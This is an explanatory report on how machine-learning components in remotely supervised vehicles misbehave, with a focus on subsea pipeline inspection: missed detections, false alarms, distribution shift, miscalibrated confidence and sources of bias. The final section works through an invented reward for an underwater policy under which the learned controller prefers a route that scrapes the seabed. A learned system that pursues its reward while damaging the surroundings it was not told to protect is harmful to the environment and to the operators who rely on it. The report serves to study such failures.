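# Unintended misbehaviour of machine-learning components in remote unmanned operations, and its environmental and financial consequences

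## Unmanned systems operated from a distance, and where machine learning works in them

A remote unmanned operation is work that a vehicle or an installation does with nobody on board or on site, while people supervise it from a distance or leave it alone for a time. Underwater robots inspect pipelines, uncrewed boats chart the seabed, drones deliver parcels and driverless cars carry passengers. Most of these machines rely on some machine-learning software, which engineers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. Such software sometimes gives a wrong output even though no part has broken and nobody has attacked it. When the people responsible are far away, the error can continue for hours before anyone notices, and a leak may go unreported or a vehicle may be lost.

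In 2019 the survey company Swire Seabed inspected four pipelines near Bergen, Norway, 175 km in all, for the oil company Equinor. Hydro International's *The Road to Autonomy* describes the set-up. A HUGIN, an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) that travels without a cable, inspected the pipelines. An uncrewed boat, the SEA-KIT Maxlimer, launched it and picked it up, up to 100 km from shore. The operators sat in a control centre on land, though the rules at the time still required a guard vessel nearby.

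The HUGIN photographed the pipe as the vehicle moved along it, and two extra onboard computers processed the data. One ran a neural network that found the pipe in the images and calculated the position of its top. The other cleaned the data, checked their quality and raised an alarm under set conditions, such as poor visibility, gaps in coverage, a missing sensor signal or no pipeline in view. Alarms went to the boat as short acoustic messages and then to shore, where an operator decided whether to give the vehicle a new task. The detailed inspection came later, on land, where other machine-learning programs went through the recordings and marked the pipe's joints and its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion.

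The operators on shore therefore knew only what the alarms reported, and each alarm covered a condition that someone had anticipated. A network that mistook a scar in the sand for the pipe would have triggered none of the four alarms listed here.

### The autonomy stack

The autonomy stack is the chain of software between a vehicle's sensors and its propellers. Its layers are perception, state estimation, planning, control and fallback. A learned component is any part of the stack whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots*, that underwater stacks have traditionally consisted of separate modules built on explicit physical models. Some layers now use learning much more than others.

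Machine learning is best suited to perception, the task of turning raw sensor data into statements about the surroundings. HUGIN vehicles have for years followed pipelines without it, using PipeTracker, a program that finds the pipe in sonar data by hand-designed image analysis. Hydro International's *Automatic detection of seafloor pipelines with deep learning* presents a learned alternative. Researchers adapted a standard network for finding objects in photographs to the output of a multibeam echo sounder, a sonar that measures depth across a strip of seabed, and trained it on hand-labelled data from 15 missions. It detected pipelines correctly in over 85% of new cases. That may be good enough for following a pipe, since a pipe missed in one stretch of data usually reappears in the next, but it would be poor for finding a crack, which may show in only one image.

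State estimation works out where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Satellite positioning does not reach under water, so an AUV adds up its own measured motion from a known starting point, and the errors add up as well. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which is conventional mathematics. In the simplest case the filter holds a predicted value x with variance P, receives a measurement z with variance R, and computes

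x_new = x + K (z − x), where K = P / (P + R).

The gain K determines how far the measurement moves the estimate. P grows between measurements at a rate called the process noise, which engineers traditionally chose in advance. *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) reviews neural networks that adjust this setting during the mission. The networks leave the filter's equations unchanged, but one that sets the process noise far too low keeps P, and therefore K, small, so even an accurate sensor has almost no influence on the estimated position.

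Machine learning can also substitute for a sensor. AUVs measure their speed over the seabed with a Doppler velocity log, a sonar that loses its signal over soft ground or too far above the bottom. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports networks that predict the vehicle's velocity without the log. On three new sets of mission data, the predicted velocities gave smaller average position errors than dead reckoning with the log. All three sets came from only two days, so they cover a narrow sample of sea conditions.

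Most route planning is still done by ordinary code. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) divides it into global and local planning. A global planner searches a prior map for a collision-free path with algorithms such as A\*, and a local planner then adjusts that path as the sonar picks up obstacles. Machine learning, where it is used, tends to handle the local planning. For example, *Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) pairs a geometric global planner with learned policies that steer around moving obstacles.

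Control turns the route into thruster commands. The most common controller, PID, computes each command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control is more elaborate and uses a model of the vehicle to optimise the next stretch of motion. Engineers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, but Vishwakarma's survey lists its need for data and computing power as obstacles on small onboard computers. Fallback, meaning what the vehicle does when normal operation is no longer trusted, usually consists of a few written rules.

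*Mission Planning and Safety Assessment for Pipeline Inspection Using Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Aubard, Quijano and colleagues, 2024) describes a design, built for simulation, that combines a neural network with hand-written rules. The network looks for the pipe in sonar images, and a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of conditions and actions, chooses the vehicle's next action. The vehicle sweeps the area in rows until the network reports a pipe, then approaches and tracks it, recording each position. If the reports stop, the vehicle searches again. When a timer runs out, the software treats the pipe as fully tracked and sends the vehicle back over the recorded positions to take photographs. A low battery or a restricted zone overrides these steps and makes the vehicle surface.

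The team also expressed safety rules in formal logic so that a model checker, a program that explores every state of a formal model, could look for violations. But the model represents the network's report only as a variable with two values, pipe lost or not lost. If the network misses a half-buried stretch for long enough, the timer runs out and the rest of the pipe is not photographed, even though the tree has followed its specification.

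### Unmanned operations in 2026

Offshore, uncrewed vehicles survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor wind farms. Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) cites a count by the consultancy Intelatus of 825 designs and prototypes of uncrewed boats, autonomous ships, autonomous underwater vehicles and underwater gliders, from more than 300 suppliers. The count covers models, so it does not show how many vehicles are at sea. Increasingly, the supplier keeps the vehicle, runs the mission from its own control centre and sells the client processed data, so a pipeline's owner may never operate the robot that inspects it.

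The examples vary widely in size. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate began using a new HUGIN in June 2026, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (2026). Some of the bigger uncrewed boats can now lower a second robot to the seabed, typically a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which a pilot steers through a cable while watching live video.

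ROVs still do most of the close inspection. *SAGE* (2026), a study of autonomous subsea inspection, states that divers and ROVs under direct human supervision largely carry out such work. Hydro International's *The evolution of uncrewed subsea pipeline inspection* reports that the survey company DeepOcean inspects about 10,000 km of pipeline a year, mainly with ROVs. The article calls the Swire Seabed trials a partial success that nobody took further, partly because the AUV could neither recharge nor transfer its data between dives. DeepOcean is instead moving the people ashore. Its 24-metre uncrewed vessel, USV Challenger, carries an ROV, and operators control it from a centre in Haugesund. By December 2025 it had completed one cable inspection trial and was preparing for its first pipeline. DeepOcean also uses machine-learning tools to help its staff review video and images. An error in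 this review can leave a defect undiscovered, as can an error during the inspection on the seabed.

The best public figures are for driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered rides in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Stumpf puts its fleet in October at roughly 4,000 cars (*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in California alone in September, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

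Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California over the third quarter at which Waymo's remote staff assisted a driverless car. That is about 1,760 a day, or one for every 200 miles or so. The staff do not normally drive the cars. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the SAE J3016 standard, which defines remote assistance as giving a driverless vehicle information or advice in a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The vehicle still does the driving, whereas in remote driving a distant person takes over. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) adds that the distinction depends on how the task is divided between the operator and the vehicle, not on the operator's equipment.

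Inspection drones photograph power lines and flare stacks, and delivery drones fly beyond their supervisors' sight. Offshore wind turbines and some oil and gas platforms run without resident staff. Technicians visit for maintenance, and between visits operators in a control room elsewhere monitor the instruments, often with software trained to recognise normal vibration or temperature.

### What distance changes

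The first difference is the communication link. Radio fades quickly in seawater, so an AUV at any distance communicates by sound. Vishwakarma and colleagues put the range of acoustic links at up to 20 km, with low data rates and long delays. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres a second in water, so a message takes about 13 seconds each way at that range, which is too long for an operator to steer the vehicle around a rock.

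Hydro International's *Robotic intelligence for subsea cable inspection* describes trials of a cable-inspecting AUV at the University of Southampton. The vehicle collected 146 gigabytes of data on one cable survey, which its software reduced to 188 kilobytes. Sending this by satellite from the surface took about 20 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly thirty years. Learned software compared every image with reference pictures from the operators and transmitted a selection of the closest matches. This works well for a known object such as a cable repeater, but damage that resembles none of the reference pictures is less likely to reach the operators.

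Operators on land face a milder form of the same problem. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) lists delay, limited awareness of the surroundings and insufficient feedback among the main difficulties of remote driving, and notes that people cope better with a small steady delay than with one that keeps changing. A remote operator does not feel the hull scrape or smell gas. Operators also divide their attention between vehicles. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time to deal with vehicles in trouble, for a fleet of thousands.

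DeepOcean has found that two days may pass before staff can examine an AUV's data and check its work. The vehicle's estimate of its position also becomes less accurate in the meantime. The Southampton engineers put the error of good inertial navigation at about 1% of the distance travelled, so a vehicle that covers 100 km in a day without external position fixes may be a kilometre from where its software places it.

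Finally, a stranded AUV is harder to recover than a stranded robotaxi. A van can collect the robotaxi from the roadside, but recovering the AUV requires a ship, tolerable weather and knowledge of where to look.

### Misbehaviour and related terms

From here on, misbehaviour means an output or action that the designers and operators did not intend and that neither an attacker nor a broken part caused. One example is a network that receives images from a working camera in murky water and reports bare sand where a pipe lies. By contrast, a flooded camera housing is a hardware fault, a forged satellite signal that draws a drone off course is a cyberattack, and a mistyped coordinate is an operator error. These categories can overlap in practice. For example, an operator who dismisses a true alarm after fifty false ones has made an error that the software helped to cause.

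A detector can miss a real hazard (a missed detection, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). Most detectors compute a score and report a hazard when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse, so the choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each error. Some inspection software uses anomaly detection, which looks for data that differ from the normal, often without any labelled examples of the hazard.

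Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a network trained on clean pipes in clear water may be used on pipes covered in marine growth. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as depth, weather and traffic. A vehicle can stay inside this domain and still receive shifted data. The domain may specify a depth and a minimum visibility but not the colour of the silt, even though the network has come to depend on that colour without anybody knowing.

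The concern that ties these terms together appears in Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen's *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 paper on offshore inspection written at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology with support from Equinor. The vehicle's task, as they describe it, is to recognise early warning signs on an asset or in the water around it and report them to the control room in real time. Corrosion, cracks or a chemical leak that it fails to notice can develop to a critical state. They conclude that any unintended misbehaviour during remote operations can have severe environmental and financial consequences, and that the machine-learning processes behind autonomy therefore need validation and improvement. (They abbreviate "unmanned autonomous system" to UAS, which in aviation stands for an unmanned aircraft system, so the abbreviation is best avoided.)

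Their reasoning is that pipeline cracks are rare, so the training data contain few examples or none, and an anomaly detector may dismiss a real one. The argument is plausible, and *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) likewise warns that a missed pipeline defect may have environmental, economic and safety consequences. Neither statement is a measurement, however. The 2021 paper is conceptual and proposes a framework for ranking and acting on warnings. It documents no accident in which a learned component missed a leak, and it does not estimate how often such components err or how often their errors cause environmental or financial harm.

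## Missed hazards, false alarms and misread surroundings

Most of a pipeline is usually intact, so very few of an inspection vehicle's images show damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 200,000 images show damage, and that engineers can choose between two thresholds for the detector. Setting A finds 95% of the damaged images and raises a false alarm on 1% of the intact ones. Setting B finds 80% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. The last column of the table adds, for comparison, a detector that never reports anything.

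| | Setting A | Setting B | Never reports damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged images found | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| Damaged images missed | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 200 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 7% | no alarms |
| Accuracy over all images | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

With setting A, a reviewer would have to open about 106 flagged images for each one that shows damage. Setting B reduces this to about 14 but misses three more images that show damage. The better choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on how much the camera's pictures overlap. If the camera takes five overlapping pictures of every spot, the 20 images of damage may show only four damaged places, and missing one image matters little. But overlapping pictures share the same murk and lighting, so a detector that misses one will often miss the others too.

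The general formula is short. If p is the share of images that show damage, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Only one image in 10,000 shows damage (p = 0.0001), so even a small false-alarm rate f produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the detector catches 95% of the damaged images, it could raise only one false alarm per about 10,500 intact images for half of its alarms to be real.

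In the bottom row of the table, the detector that never reports damage has the highest accuracy of the three, meaning the largest share of correct predictions. Engineers who report accuracy as a measure of reliability can therefore mislead their readers. Spahić and colleagues observe that people in machine learning commonly treat the two as the same thing.

### Rare hazards treated as noise

The rarity of damage also affects training, which adjusts a network to reduce its average error over the training images. If every image counts equally, the 20 images of damaged pipes account for 0.01% of that average, so learning to recognise damage barely reduces the error. Engineers can give each damaged image about 10,000 times the weight of an intact one, so that the two groups count equally. But those 20 images then determine half of the training, and the network may memorise them, including irrelevant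 details such as a rock beside the pipe in one of them.

Anomaly detection doesn't need labelled examples of damage. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random values until every data point stands alone. An unusual point ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one, so the number of splits indicates how unusual a point is. The method finds unusual things, which may or may not be dangerous. A crab, a lost fishing net and a dented anode can all stand out, but a hairline crack may not, because it covers so few pixels that its image looks much like the thousands around it.

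Someone has to decide which anomalies to ignore, and a rare hazard can be missed as a result. *Risk-Informed Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Inspection on Subsea Pipelines* (2023), Rialda Spahić's doctoral thesis, describes both missed hazards and false alarms. Anomaly detection can discard under-represented data as noise. It also tends to rely on correlations without their context, which leads to false alarms, a serious drawback when a vehicle has to react in real time.

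### Spahić's study of 204,000 pipeline images

Spahić's thesis addresses the lack of evidence of damage in the data, a problem Spahić had raised in the 2021 paper. The defence slides, which have the same title as the thesis, present three case studies, and only the last uses pictures of pipelines.

In the first study, Spahić examined whether machine learning is affected by whether a person or a computer steers the vehicle that collects the data. Spahić used 20,187 sensor measurements from aquatic drones, some remotely operated and some autonomous, to classify water flow. The two kinds of data did not differ significantly. However, the classes were highly imbalanced, and the findings include a high number of reported anomalies, 10%, from the under-represented class. Harmless data can look anomalous simply because they are rare in the dataset.

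The second case study tested whether risk analysis could separate hazards from other anomalies. It used 2,584 records of seismic events, adapted from research on hazard prediction in coal mines. Specialists had already assessed the hazards in categories from no impact to high impact. Spahić used these assessments to sort and rank what the anomaly detector reported, and this separated the hazards from other anomalies. However, a new photograph of a pipeline would not come with the expert assessment that each of these records had.

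Equinor provided 204,000 pipeline images recorded by an autonomous underwater drone, but they showed too little damage to train a classifier. Spahic's later presentation, *Risk-informed Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Subsea Pipelines*, describes the usual ways to address this problem. Engineers can generate more data through simulation, laboratory work, physical extrapolation or generative AI, or they can set limits for what counts as normal and write rules for the rest. The drawbacks it lists include high computing costs, data that represent the real environment poorly and, particularly with fixed limits, an inability to handle novelties.

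Spahić instead created synthetic damage on real photographs. The technique, guided image interpolation, needs only the existing images, so the pipe, seabed and lighting around the damage remain real. Spahić then used a convolutional neural network to sort the images into damaged and undamaged. Such a network passes small filters over the picture, first detecting edges and colours and then combining them into larger patterns. The method also marked where the damage lay. The examples include a damaged pipe with a dislocated anode cover beside the damage, and another with background noise.

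Spahić, Poolla, Hepsø and Lundteigen published this work in 2023 as *Image-based and risk-informed detection of Subsea Pipeline damage*. Spahić's two presentations describe the result as a cheap source of training data that improves training, and as a method whose output is easier to explain because it points to a place on the pipe. The presentations give no detection or false-alarm rate, so they can't be used to compare the classifier with settings A and B.

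The slides report that the network recognised only one type of anomaly, mechanical damage, whereas Spahic's list of external warning signs also includes leaks, corrosion, debris, nearby objects and poor support from the seabed. The network also misclassified smaller damage, and one slide shows a damaged pipe that it had classed as undamaged.

Part of the reason is that Spahić had limited computing power and shrank the images before classifying them, which loses information. For example, shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 400 would reduce a crack 5 pixels wide to half a pixel, and it would blend into the steel around it. This loss matters because early warning signs are usually small. Keeping the full size would mean processing a hundred times as many pixels.

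If a network is trained and tested on images of synthetic damage, a good score does not show that it can find real damage. Mai, Liniger and Pedersen (2025), in *Semantic segmentation using synthetic images of underwater marine-growth*, trained networks on two sets of more than 1,000 computer-rendered images each, showing marine growth, ship hulls and parts of offshore structures. The networks were highly accurate on other synthetic images. On real images, the results were promising in two of three cases, but the networks still confused some classes.

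In a doctoral thesis on non-destructive testing (inspecting materials without damaging them), Mroszczak (2024) also found that high performance on synthetic data did not necessarily carry over to real data. However, when real examples were scarce, training a model first on synthetic data and then adjusting it on real measurements improved detection substantially. Spahić's approach probably has an advantage over fully rendered scenes because only the damage is artificial, although the damage is also the most important part for the network to recognise correctly.

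#### Sorting anomalies by how they change

Spahić's thesis work also proposes a way of sorting anomalies. The basic division is between noise, which leads to false alarms, rare data that indicate a hazard, and novelties, which nobody has seen before. A single photograph often cannot settle which of these it shows, so Spahić adds categories based on change over time:

- Frequent anomalies keep occurring, such as marine growth that covers the early signs of decay.
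- Reappearing anomalies come and go, for example with the seasons, and may need no extra attention.
- Expanding anomalies grow, as corrosion does, and the task is to recognise when they approach a dangerous state.

The proposal is conceptual, and Spahić does not report testing it on pipelines. It makes sense for corrosion, where growth between two surveys is better evidence than a stain's appearance in one. But the software must find the same spot again, which is hard when the vehicle's estimated position may be off by hundreds of metres, unless it can count pipe joints or use some other landmark. The category of reappearing anomalies also carries a risk, because a leak that depends on the pressure in the pipe comes and goes too, and software trained to recognise seasonal changes could misclassify it as one.

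### Murky water, glare and other unfamiliar conditions

A detector with a working camera can also miss a familiar kind of damage because viewing conditions have changed. Water absorbs and scatters light, so an object's contrast falls roughly as e^(−cd), where d is its distance from the camera and c is higher in murkier water. In fairly clear water, with c at 0.2 per metre, a crack in a steel pipe 3 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast with the steel around it. If stirred-up silt raises c to 1 per metre, the crack keeps only 5%.

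In the invented example, assume that the detector's scores for intact images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores for damaged images follow an equally wide curve with a mean of 3.95. Setting A then corresponds to a threshold of 2.33 and setting B to one of 3.09. If murky water lowers the scores of the damaged images by one unit, setting A finds 15 of the 20 instead of 19, and setting B finds 9 instead of 16. The number of false alarms stays the same, so the operators still receive about 2,000 alarms with setting A or 200 with setting B, and have no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

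Changes that cause more false alarms are easier to notice. If marine growth raises the scores of the intact images by one unit, setting A produces about 18,000 false alarms and setting B about 3,700. An operator will see at once that the detector no longer suits the conditions. Missed detections produce no alarms, so few alarms in poor visibility may mean that the detector is missing hazards.

*Why Domain Matters* (2026), a preliminary study of underwater object detection, notes that the water's appearance varies with place, season, weather and depth. It also describes an earlier test of a sea-urchin detector at several locations, in which the detector did worse at one of them. The researchers attributed this to the platform that carried the camera there, which produced blurrier pictures from farther away. An inspection company could change its images in a similar way by moving its software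 to a new vehicle that flies a metre higher above the pipe. However, the researchers' explanation relies on manual inspection of the failures, and *Why Domain Matters* criticises the lack of a more systematic method.

The benchmark *Why Domain Matters* (2026) labels underwater images by their physical conditions, so that engineers can test an existing detector on each condition separately. An average over all images can hide poor performance in one condition. For example, a hypothetical detector that finds 95% of objects in clear water and 40% in murky water still averages about 90% if only a tenth of the objects are in murky water.

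Newer networks still have this problem. *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models* (2025) tested five recent versions (YOLOv8 to YOLOv12) of a widely used family of fast object detectors and found that they performed worse on noisy and distorted underwater images. *Automated Pipe Defect Identification in Underwater Robot Imagery with Deep Learning* (2026) reports that scattered light and turbidity cause low accuracy and missed detections in traditional pipeline inspection methods, and argues for better methods based on machine learning for this reason.

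In *YOLO-Based Pipeline Monitoring in Challenging Visual Environments*, Dhungana, Fresta and colleagues (2025) tried two standard ways to clean up images of an underwater pipeline before a network receives them, one that strengthens local contrast and one that removes haze. The images became clearer to the human eye, but the processing can introduce artefacts and change fine detail. The team warns that networks may then trace the pipe's edges less accurately, and suggests instead varying the training images in ways that keep their natural structure. *Robust Object Detection of Underwater Robot based on Domain Generalization* (2025) also focuses on training, and reports the highest robustness among the methods it compared. That test used a synthetic dataset of underwater conditions, so it does not show how well the method works when real water conditions change.

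Above the surface, the causes differ. A drone over the sea films a moving, reflective background, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists reflections, haze, a faint horizon and large differences in the apparent size of objects as sources of distribution shift. Glare and boat wakes also cause failures in tracking, where the software has to recognise the same object from one frame to the next. A wake is bright, long and attached to the boat, so a tracker may follow it instead of the boat. Raindrops on the lens blur part of every picture until they run off.

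Luiza Ribeiro Marnet's thesis contributed to MarinaPipe, a set of real pipeline images taken in water so shallow that rays of sunlight are visible. A moving line of sunlight on a pipe could easily be mistaken for a scratch. Marnet's literature review found that large underwater datasets are scarce and industrial ones even scarcer, which makes it difficult for developers to test in advance how their software handles such conditions.

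### Reliance on background cues

A network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, because training reinforces any pattern that separates the classes, even one unrelated to the hazard. If most damaged pipes in the training data lie on rock and most intact ones on sand, the network can score well by recognising rock. It will then miss cracks in pipes on sand and raise false alarms for intact pipes on rock.

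Spahić and colleagues cite research by Liu and Ma on surveillance videos, which found that anomaly detectors based much of their output on the background. Liu and Ma proposed guiding training towards the region where the anomaly occurs, so that the network learns the event itself. The evidence comes from fixed cameras on land, and the effect ought to be weaker for a vehicle moving along a pipe, because the background changes. But a dataset with very few damaged places also shows damage against very few backgrounds, so a detector could still learn to rely on them.

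A network trained on images of synthetic damage may learn to detect traces of the editing, such as a slight blur at the edge of each artificial dent, instead of the damage. Similarly, when researchers fix printed markers beside an object to record its exact position, the network may learn to detect the markers instead of the object, since they appear in every training picture and may be easier to recognise.

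Spahić's method marks the suspected damage on the image, which helps to expose such errors. If the mark is on a patch of seabed, a reviewer knows that the alarm has nothing to do with the pipe. Missed cracks can't be checked this way because they aren't marked. Engineers can look for the cause of misses by testing the network on the same damage against different backgrounds. Synthetic images are useful for this because engineers can control the background.

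### Confidence that stays high

Detectors usually report a confidence with each output, and it would be convenient if that number fell whenever the picture became unfamiliar. Often it does not, and the reason lies partly in how a classifier computes it. The network gives each class a raw score z, and the last step, the softmax function, converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n)).

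If a network's only classes are "intact pipe" and "damaged pipe", and their scores are 6 and 1, its reported confidence in "intact pipe" is 99.3%. This confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores. There is no class for "neither", so the network divides 100% between the two classes even when the picture shows a cloud of silt, and a difference of 5 still gives 99.3%.

A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Calibration can fail even in clear water, because it depends on how common the hazard is. Suppose a network is trained on equal numbers of images of intact and damaged pipes, which synthetic damage makes possible, and is perfectly calibrated on that mix. When it reports damage with 99% confidence, the image is 99 times as likely to show a damaged pipe as an intact one, given equal numbers of both. If only one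 image in 10,000 from the real pipeline shows damage, the odds that the reported damage is real are 99 to 9,999, a probability of about 1%.

Engineers can correct for this by multiplying the odds as above if they know how rare damage is, but they usually have only a rough idea. The correction also doesn't help when silt or glare makes the scores themselves wrong.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (2021) suggests that drones on emergency missions should not rely on the vision model's confidence score alone. The proposed software would also estimate the model's uncertainty, check whether the surroundings resemble its training data, and adjust how independently the drone acts based on the results. The paper is a workshop proposal for a system that had not yet been built, so it is stronger evidence for the problem than for the solution. The discussion of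 runtime monitors addresses how well such checks work during a mission.

### Where the errors enter the learning process

To work out what an engineer should change when a detector fails, Spahić and colleagues use a framework by Suresh and Guttag, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes six sources of harm by the stage of the process at which they arise. The final version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), adds a seventh, learning bias. Suresh and Guttag's examples concern people, in areas such as medicine, hiring and criminal justice. The inspection examples in the table are illustrations.

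| Source of harm | How it arises | Inspection example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe leads to a harmful output. | A company has always inspected its newer pipelines most. A model that learns from this record where to inspect next keeps neglecting the old ones. |
| Representation bias | The training data contain too little of something the system will meet in use. | Nearly all the training images show clean pipes, and the vehicle inspects an overgrown one. |
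| Measurement bias | The recorded feature or label is a poor substitute for the thing of interest. | "Intact" means that a reviewer saw no damage, so corrosion under marine growth counts as intact. |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that need different treatment. | A brown patch is rust on bare steel but only sediment on a plastic coating, and one model judges both. |
| Learning bias | Choices in the modelling widen differences in performance. | Engineers compress a network to fit the onboard computer, and it gets worse mainly at rare types of damage. |
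| Evaluation bias | The test data or the measure of success do not match the use. | The test images come from the same survey as the training images. |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its intended task. | Software for sorting images on shore decides on board which images to delete. |

As an example of learning bias, Suresh and Guttag cite work by Hooker and colleagues, who found that making networks more compact can worsen their performance on under-represented data in particular. With less capacity, a network retains information about the most frequent features. This matters for any vehicle with a small computer and a limited battery.

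The study by Dhungana and colleagues illustrates evaluation bias. It compared versions of YOLO on 647 labelled frames from a single survey mission along a 1 km pipeline in Porto, Portugal. It used the first 60% of the frames for training, the next 20% for choosing between models and the last 20% for testing. Keeping the frames in order was sensible, because a random split would have put near-identical neighbours into both training and test data. But the test still measures performance on the same pipe with the same vehicle, so it cannot show how well a network would perform in the North Sea.

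One of the study's measures, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the predicted and true outlines of the pipe by the total area the two cover. If a network leaves out a corroded patch that makes up 1% of the pipe in the picture, and gets everything else right, it scores 0.99. That is a fair score for software that has to follow the pipe, but not for software that has to find corrosion.

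Suresh and Guttag's main practical point is that more data fixes only some of these problems. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. Adding records of more women helps, because the original data contained too few. More data doesn't help a colleague whose model rates women as poor job candidates, because the labels are ratings from people who may be biased.

More images of overgrown pipelines will help a network that has seen too few, but not if the labels are wrong. Stamoulakatos (2023), in a thesis on subsea pipeline inspection, notes that the work still depends on human annotators going through immense amounts of data, and the 2026 benchmark *Why Domain Matters* calls noisy or inconsistent labels a major challenge in underwater detection. If annotators cannot see corrosion beneath the growth, more images will add more wrong labels. The company would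 have to clean a sample of pipes or measure the thickness of their walls to check for corrosion.

The 2021 paper by Spahić and colleagues describes historical bias as learning from data that do not reflect an accurate picture of the world. That is nearly the opposite of the definition in its source, where Suresh and Guttag say the bias can arise even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled. A company that follows the 2021 definition will try to make its inspection records more accurate, but if it has neglected old pipelines, a model trained on perfectly accurate records will still learn to neglect them.

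Photographs also don't show some causes of damage. Spahic, Lundteigen and Hepsø (2023), in *Context-based and image-based subsea pipeline degradation monitoring*, describe corrosion as the result of competing factors, including location, soil composition and marine life. They propose a map of this knowledge to help software interpret what the camera records. A network that receives only photographs cannot distinguish two identical-looking brown stains, even if one lies in much more corrosive soil.

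## Wrong decisions by learned planners and controllers

A learned planner or controller can receive accurate information about its surroundings and still choose a harmful action. Engineers usually train such components by reinforcement learning. The component, called a policy, receives the vehicle's current state, such as its speed and its distance from the pipe, and returns an action, such as a thruster command. After each action, the training program computes a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards over a mission of T steps,

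J = E[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T],

where E stands for the average over chance variations such as currents and sensor noise. Engineers write the reward but do not choose the behaviour that maximises it, which may be one they never considered.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that was trained with this method and flies using only its onboard sensors and computer. In training, the policy gained reward for progress towards the next gate, for keeping that gate in the camera's view and for smooth commands. It lost 5 points for hitting a gate or the ground. Swift raced three human champions on a real track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the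 best human time.

### A reward that omits something important

Four of Swift's ten defeats followed a collision with the opponent's drone. The reward did not penalise hitting an opponent, but a penalty alone would not have helped because Swift had no information about where the opponent was. Another four defeats came from hitting gates, which the reward did penalise, and in the other two Swift was slower.

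When the omitted harm falls on the surroundings, researchers call it a side effect. Suppose an underwater vehicle has to photograph a half-buried pipeline and receives this reward every second:

r = k·Δs − 0.2.

Here Δs is the length of newly photographed pipe in metres, k is the contrast of the pictures, and 0.2 is the penalty for each second of battery use. The water is fairly murky, so k = e^(−0.5d) at a distance of d metres from the pipe. The reward favours sharp pictures of the whole pipe without delay, as the client wants, but it has no term for touching the seabed.

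The table compares three invented routes along 100 m of pipe. On the lowest route, the hull scrapes the uneven ground beside the pipe for 20 seconds, and the vehicle slows from 1 to 0.8 metres a second. The last two columns subtract a penalty w for each second of contact.

| Distance from pipe | Duration | Seabed contact | Score with no contact term | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
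| 2 m | 100 s | none | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 1 m | 100 s | none | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| 0.5 m | 125 s | 20 s | 52.9 | 42.9 | 32.9 |

Without a contact term, the scraping route scores best, so training would favour it regardless of what lives on the seabed. A penalty of 0.5 doesn't change this, because the sharper pictures still add more to the score than the penalty subtracts. The 1-metre route scores best only when w is above 0.61.

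Even w = 1 fails where the hull scrapes the ground for only 5 seconds, because the lowest route then scores 47.9. Five seconds of contact could destroy a coral, while 20 seconds in bare sand might do little harm, so contact time is a poor measure of damage. Engineers who cannot quantify the damage may do better to forbid low heights.

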